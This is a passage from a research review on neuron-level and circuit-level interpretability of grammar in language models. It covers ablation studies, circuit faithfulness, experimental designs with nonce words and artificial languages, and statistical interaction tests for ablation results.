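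Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was small, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where it was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds for grammar, it matters most for Jabberwocky and the position rules, where the models were close to guessing and their margins were probably small. The neurons identified as responsible for such a judgement may be only one of several possible sets.

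### Two early tests of neuron-level claims

Researchers raised many of these problems years before the experiment on H and L. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, studied word properties such as tense, number and gender in two multilingual models. At the time, researchers usually trained a probe to predict a property, used it to rank neurons, and then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov tested probes with rankings from other probes and found that a strong probe with a random or even reversed ranking could beat a weaker probe with its own best ranking. A high score could therefore come from the probe rather than the neurons.

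They also distinguished information that neurons encode from information that the model uses. In most cases, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 of multilingual BERT without making its word predictions worse. They then shifted neurons towards the values typical of a different property, such as from masculine to feminine. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons made 1% of predictions wrong, and none of these were the right word in the wrong gender.

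Zeroing had missed neurons that could change gender. But the shifts were large, reaching eight times the usual difference between masculine and feminine for the top-ranked neuron. Such shifts probably created off-distribution activations, so the result shows that these neurons can change gender, but not that the model normally uses them to do so.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from the roughly 1,700 with the highest scores. The neurons responded to only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases that they responded to fitted the descriptions.

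Next, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. For example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is" while one neuron is set to the value it had for the year 2000. If that neuron alone encodes the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity matched the concept did much better, but it took hundreds of them, and no single neuron was enough in any task. The test is demanding, because a neuron that supplied a tenth of the information about the year would also fail it.

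Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that criticism of single-neuron studies coincided with growing interest in larger groups of components and in sparse autoencoders, which look for features spread across neurons. In 2026, several groups returned to studying neurons, using better methods.

### The case for neurons

Some neurons have simple functions. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neurons in the MLPs of Meta's OPT models over more than five million tokens. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it responded at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors. One responded to "school", "schools", "schooling" and similar tokens. Other neurons responded to particular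 sequences of two or three tokens.

Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position regardless of the text. That position is counted from the start of the prompt, so these neurons are poorly suited to a rule like "insert 'doesn't' at position 5", where the position is counted from the start of the sentence. After ten worked examples of varying length, the fifth word of the test sentence could be at many different positions in the prompt.

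Neurons that detect fixed word sequences could help a model distinguish familiar sequences from unfamiliar ones, so their existence makes sequence-level familiarity a more plausible explanation. However, Voita and colleagues recorded when neurons respond and what they would add to the prediction. They didn't remove any neurons, so their results don't show how much the models depend on them.

Arora and colleagues provide the missing causal evidence for grammar. When they kept about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and replaced the others with averages, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. Replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. In some test sentences, such as "The athlete that the managers like does", the noun nearest the verb is plural but the verb must be singular. Neurons that only favoured familiar neighbouring words should do badly on these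 sentences, so the result is evidence for something more structural, at least with real words in simple sentences.

Even one neuron can change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model for the capital of the state containing a given city, such as Dallas. Rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions.

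Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such sets without choosing a task first. They used ten million prompts to look for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were repeatedly important together. One set has six neurons, each in a different layer, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. The table gives its effects on prompts that end in "an". Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the changed predictions are from the originals, with 0 meaning no change.

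| Neurons zeroed in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top word's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the six and four others that rank among the most important for more than 20% of prompts | 0.053 | 0.08 |

In the second row, only 10 of 86,016 neurons were left working. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a study that ablated neurons one at a time would have missed them all. The neurons are sufficient only in a limited sense, though, because attention and the MLPs in the other 26 layers still worked normally. Sets like this explained at least one layer's contribution for only 10.3% of new prompts. The other prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant ones.

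The effect is large and repeatable, but these experiments cannot distinguish between two explanations. The six neurons could implement the English rule that "an" goes before a vowel, or they could reproduce the frequencies of word sequences, since "an" is followed by a vowel far more often than by a consonant.

### Circuits

The main alternative to listing important neurons is to look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is replaced. Its nodes can be neurons, attention heads or whole MLPs, and its edges are the connections between them. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons form a circuit without specified edges. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits made up of edges between attention heads and MLPs.

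To test a circuit, they used pairs of inputs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The circuit works normally on the first input, while everything outside it takes its values from the second, called the corrupted input. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the intact model's score on the task, m_C is its score when only the circuit works normally, and m_0 is its score when the whole model runs on the corrupted input. In the keys example, the score is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs. If m is 0.6, m_0 is −0.5 and m_C is 0.435, then F = 0.935 / 1.1 = 0.85. An F of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour. An F above 1 suggests the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the correct answer.

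*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the behaviour must survive removing *any* combination of parts outside the circuit. Removing them all at once can hide two parts that matter but cancel each other out.

Finding a circuit addresses the objection about sufficiency, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model is responding to structure or to familiarity. The circuit contains whatever the model uses to distinguish the two inputs, so the choice of inputs matters as much as it does for a localizer.

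### Overlap and shared function can disagree

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five were formal tasks, which concern the form of language. These included agreement, the wug test, and knowing that roses are a type of flower. The other five were functional tasks, which required things like factual knowledge, reasoning or keeping track of objects. For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

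They compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. Cross-task faithfulness is the value of F when one task's circuit runs on the other task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

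Circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another hardly more than they do with circuits for functional tasks. Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, separates the two kinds more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer still when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons. They conclude that formal tasks share some mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them. The sharing is modest at the level of edges, where one formal task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another.

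The wug test uses invented words, so it gives direct evidence about whether a circuit depends on familiar words. In the version of the experiment that used whole components, the circuits for subject–verb agreement and for words like "ever" were found with real words, yet they also performed relatively well on the wug test. That would be surprising if they depended on familiar vocabulary. However, whole-component circuits contained about a quarter of the model's components on average, so they could include many that have nothing to do with agreement.

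The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally, however much it contributes. For example, two circuits with 100 edges each, 20 of them shared, have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Each circuit may still perform the other's task fairly well if the shared edges account for most of the performance on both tasks, but neither will if those edges only pass on general information about the text.

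The same is true of every overlap between sets of neurons. Hierarchical English and hierarchical Jabberwocky share many of their top neurons, but this does not establish that the model relies mainly on the shared neurons in both. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also removed the English neurons and measured the loss on Jabberwocky, which is better evidence of a shared function. But they didn't run the reverse test of keeping the English neurons, replacing the rest, and checking whether the model could still judge Jabberwocky.

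## How could an experiment tell the explanations apart?

To tell the explanations apart, an experiment has to vary the vocabulary, the rule and the removed neurons separately. It also needs at least one comparison in which structural sensitivity and sequence-level familiarity would produce different results. The Jabberwocky experiment had no such comparison.

### A crossed design

The model judges sentences that test hierarchical or linear rules, with either real words or nonce words. The researcher measures accuracy on each of these four kinds of sentence in the intact model and again after ablating H, L or a control set C. The researcher chooses C without regard to grammar, but so that ablating it raises perplexity on ordinary text as much as ablating H does.

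The researcher selects H and L using half of the real-word sentences, then tests them on the other half and on the nonce sentences. Errors should occur at different places in the sentence, so that no single cue, such as a final article, is enough to detect them.

The unrelated task keeps the format of the prompt but contains no sentences to judge. For example, the prompt could contain ten numbers, each labeled "Yes" if it is above 50 and "No" otherwise, and the model would then label an eleventh. Neurons that help the model learn from examples or choose between "Yes" and "No" should matter for this task too.

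In the table, "H > L" means that removing H costs the model a larger share of its above-chance accuracy than removing L does.

| Task | Structural sensitivity | Sequence-level familiarity | Word-level familiarity | General damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real words, hierarchical | H > L, H > C | same as structure | H > L, H > C | H = C |
| Real words, linear | L > H, C > H | same as structure | L > H, C > H | H = C |
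| Nonce words, hierarchical | H > L, H > C | same as structure | L > H, C > H | H = C |
| Nonce words, linear | L > H, C > H | same as structure | L > H, C > H | H = C |
| Unrelated task | C > H | same as structure | C > H | H = C |

C does as much overall harm as H but spreads it more widely, so it should do more harm than H on tasks that don't need what H specialises in. If H causes only general damage, it should do as much harm as C on every task, and any gap between H and L should be the same across tasks.

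Sequence-level familiarity matches structure in every row, so separating the two takes other sentences or other models.

### Rare grammatical sentences

Some grammatical sentences are less probable than some ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why with a simple model of how people produce text. A writer has a message m and usually expresses it correctly, but makes an error with a small probability ε. If there are K possible errors, then approximately:

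P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m)

P(sentence with one particular error) ≈ P(m) × ε / K

With ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the error makes the sentence 1,000 times less probable. An ungrammatical sentence can therefore be as probable as a grammatical one if its message is 1,000 times as common. For instance, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "the moon emerge" a higher probability than "the moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons.

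Sentences like these are easy to find. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English datasets and tried five scores based on probability. Even with the best score, a random grammatical sentence beat a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. A researcher can pick sentences from this overlap to build three comparisons:

| Sentences the model has to tell apart | Effect of removing H if it tracks structure | Effect of removing H if it tracks sequence-level familiarity |
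| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable grammatical, improbable ungrammatical | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Equally probable | accuracy falls | accuracy barely changes |
| Improbable grammatical, probable ungrammatical | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |

The bottom row is the most useful because a familiarity neuron pushes the model towards the wrong answer there. Removing the neuron should therefore raise accuracy, which general damage would rarely do.

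The researcher has already used sentence probability to choose the sentences, so it can't also be the measure of accuracy. Asking the model "Is this sentence grammatical?" avoids this problem, but, as Hu and colleagues point out, the answer also depends on whether the model has learned what "grammatical" means. The researcher could instead ablate the neurons and then apply a probe like the one Wang and colleagues trained to recognise ungrammatical sentences. A version of that probe limited to about 10 neurons still worked well on BLiMP, and better than probes limited to random neurons. Those 10 neurons would also be good candidates for ablation.

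Sentence groups matched on total probability should also match in word frequency, sentence length and plausibility. If two sentences are equally probable but only one contains an error, they must also differ in something else, usually their words or their message. For models with public training text, researchers could count how often each sequence of words occurs in that text instead of relying on the model's probabilities, which may already reflect grammar the model has learned.

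The same sentences can improve the choice of neurons. Ranking neurons on improbable grammatical and probable ungrammatical sentences would remove most familiarity neurons from H, because their values would favour the wrong answer. When Li and Kim trained probes on such sentences, accuracy barely fell. They also tried the reverse, which should have helped a probe that relied on familiarity, but accuracy changed by only −2.6 to +1.5 points.

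### Making a linear rule familiar

Ordinary text contains hardly any sentences that follow a position rule, so no choice of test sentences can make such a rule familiar to an existing model. A researcher can instead train small models on text in which a linear rule is common. In this invented example, half of the training sentences contain the marker "ka" and half contain "ko":

| Rule | Simple sentence, common in training | New kind of sentence, only in the test |
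| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical: "ka" follows the whole subject of the main verb | the dog ka sleeps | the man the dog sees ka sleeps |
| Linear: "ko" follows the third word | the dog sleeps ko | the man the ko dog sees sleeps |

Both rules are now equally familiar. If the H and L neurons of ordinary models respond only to how familiar a sentence is, the new models should not develop two separate sets, and removing H or L should harm performance on both rules about equally. If neurons are sensitive to structure, removing H should still harm performance more on the "ka" rule, and removing L should harm it more on the "ko" rule.

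However, a model might simply store common word sequences around "ka" and different ones around "ko". The new kind of sentence tests this. In "the man the dog ka sees sleeps", "ka" is in the wrong place, but it stands between a noun and a verb, as it always does in simple sentences. A model relying on familiar sequences would therefore tend to choose this wrong sentence. If removing H makes the model worse at choosing "the man the dog sees ka sleeps", H does more than recognise those sequences.

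*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) shows that small models can extend a hierarchical rule in this way. The researchers trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule (move the main verb's auxiliary to the front) and a linear one (move the first auxiliary). On new sentences where the two rules gave different questions, models trained to predict every next word followed the hierarchical rule about 76% of the time on average, whereas a model that had learned the linear rule would have scored 0%. By removing attention heads, the researchers also found a subnetwork for each rule within the same trained model, so both kinds of mechanism can coexist.

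Other researchers have trained models on whole "impossible" languages, usually made by altering ordinary text. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained several GPT-2 models from scratch on English and several on each altered version of it. GPT-2 learned English more easily than the altered versions.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, extended the method to nine languages and got a different result. One of their alterations put a marker three tokens after each verb, while the comparison text had it directly after the verb, so both texts were equally long. The natural version was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. They note that they used a different tokenizer and training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

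Model size may also matter. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that the gap between natural and impossible languages narrows as models grow, and that models sometimes learn fully reversed text more efficiently than natural text. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages that models struggle with are just more complex or more random, so the linear rule in the experiment should be simple and fully predictable, like the rule for "ko".

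These studies reach different conclusions about whether transformers prefer natural languages, but the design doesn't depend on the answer. It requires that a model can learn a position rule well when the rule is common, and the results of Ziv and colleagues suggest that it can. The hierarchical rule also has to refer to phrases, which "directly after the verb" does not. Tim Hunter (2025) raises this objection to the study by Kallini and colleagues in the title of a reply that Ziv and colleagues cite.

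The experiment would need little computing time. Ziv and colleagues trained each model on 90 million tokens in about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU), so 20 models would take about 20 GPU hours, while Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU hours for their whole study. By the latter's way of counting, a model of this size has 12 × 2 × 768 = 18,432 neurons, few enough to measure each one's effect exactly instead of estimating it.

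Because both rules belong to the language the model has learned, researchers can also test them by comparing sentence probabilities, without prompting the model about grammar. The result would show what kind of mechanism this training tends to produce, but not what the H neurons in Llama 3.1 do.

### Measuring losses near chance

In the intact Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on declaratives was 94% in English and 64% in Jabberwocky. Suppose that removing H lowers these scores to 72% and 57%. Relative to where they started, the drops are 23% and 11%, so H seems to matter twice as much for English. But guessing scores 50%, so only the part above 50% can reflect the model's ability. A fairer measure is:

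D = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

D is 0.22 / 0.44 = 0.5 for English and 0.07 / 0.14 = 0.5 for Jabberwocky, so the model has lost half of its above-chance accuracy in both cases.

This correction is less precise when the baseline is low. With 1,000 test sentences, a score of 64% has a sampling error of about ±3 points, which is about a fifth of its 14-point margin above chance. D has no useful meaning when the baseline is 50% or lower, as are 5 of the 18 published scores on linear Jabberwocky. Before ablating anything, a researcher should set a minimum baseline, such as 60%, and replace rules that the intact model can't judge.

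D also isn't the only reasonable scale. Another is the number of standard deviations separating the model's evidence for acceptable and unacceptable sentences. If the evidence follows a bell curve, a fall from 94% to 72% removes 63% of that separation, and a fall from 64% to 57% removes 51%. Two losses that are equal on one scale can therefore differ on another.

### The interaction

To test whether H and L are specialised, researchers have to compare four losses at once. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes this kind of comparison as a "difference of differences", which statisticians call an interaction:

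I = [D(H, hierarchical) − D(L, hierarchical)] − [D(H, linear) − D(L, linear)]

D(H, linear), for example, is the loss on linear sentences after removing H. If removing H does only general damage, it may raise the loss more than removing L does on every type of sentence, but the two brackets will be equal and I will be about zero.

The table uses the real baselines of Llama 3.1 8B for declaratives and the negation rule, with invented scores after ablation.

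| Sentences | Intact | H removed | L removed | D for H | D for L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English hierarchical | 94% | 72% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| English linear | 83% | 76% | 67% | 21% | 48% |
| Jabberwocky hierarchical | 64% | 57% | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| Jabberwocky linear | 73% | 66% | 62% | 30% | 48% |

The interaction is (50 − 25) − (21 − 48) = 52 points for English and (50 − 29) − (30 − 48) = 39 points for Jabberwocky, so about three-quarters of the selectivity remains when the vocabulary changes. With simple relative drops, the interactions would be 23 and 10 points, and more than half of the selectivity would seem to disappear.

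Structural sensitivity and sequence-level familiarity predict a positive interaction for both vocabularies. Word-level familiarity predicts a positive interaction for English but little or no interaction for Jabberwocky, where L should do more harm on both kinds of sentence. The difference between the two interactions, 13 points in the example, estimates how much the selectivity depends on familiar words.

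A double dissociation requires the first bracket to be positive and the second to be negative. The interaction then stays positive on any scale that rises with accuracy, so the choice of scale can't have created it. A positive interaction alone isn't enough. If H did 25 points more harm than L on hierarchical sentences and both did equal harm on linear ones, I would be 25, but there would be no evidence that L is specialised.

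### Why separate significance tests are not enough

In the published Jabberwocky results, removing H and removing L had significantly different effects on hierarchical sentences but not on linear ones. Only a test of the interaction could show that this difference depends on the kind of sentence, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report none.

*Banishing "Black/White Thinking"* illustrates the mistake with two imaginary drugs. Drug A improves performance by 25 seconds, which is significant (p = 0.012), and drug B improves it by 10 seconds, which is not (p = 0.32). Both estimates have a standard error of 10 seconds. The difference between the drugs is therefore 15 seconds with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so p is about 0.29 and there is no good evidence that A works better than B.

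The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a review of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those whose design called for an interaction test. Two significant results don't show that the effects are equal either, because their sizes can still differ radically, as *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out. The remedy is to report I itself with a confidence interval.

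An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four losses instead of two. If the losses have similar, independent errors, the researcher needs about twice as much data for the same precision.

### What counts as an independent observation

The 18 values in each group of the published ablation tests come from only six models, each tested on three grammars. A model's three values depend on the same training and neurons, so if ablation harms one model unusually badly, all three of its values will be large. If values from the same model have a correlation of 0.8, the 18 values give about as much information about the average as 7 independent ones (18 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 7).

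The Mann-Whitney test also doesn't account for H and L being removed from the same models, so the published p-values could be too low or too high. Comparing the two losses within each model would cancel out much of the variation between models.

A simple solution is to calculate one interaction per model, averaged over its grammars, and test whether the six values tend to be positive. A two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03 if all six are positive and p = 0.22 if one is negative. The six values may not be fully independent, since three of the models belong to the Llama family and two to Qwen. Adding test sentences would make the estimate for each model more precise but wouldn't show how other models behave.

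When small models are trained from scratch, each training run counts as one independent observation. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) trained each of three architectures three times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the text. The sentence structures the models inferred varied considerably from run to run. Ahuja and colleagues also found that some of their models followed the hierarchical rule every time, although the average for forming questions was 76%.

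A single run per language is weak evidence. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a much lower prediction error for natural text (0.83) than for reversed text (1.81), but notes that one run per condition rules out formal statistical inference. The 54 comparisons by Ziv and colleagues aren't fully independent, because several altered versions of a language share the same baseline model.

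Training ten models on the mixed "ka" and "ko" text would give ten separate estimates of the interaction. If nine of the ten were positive, a sign test would give p = 0.02.
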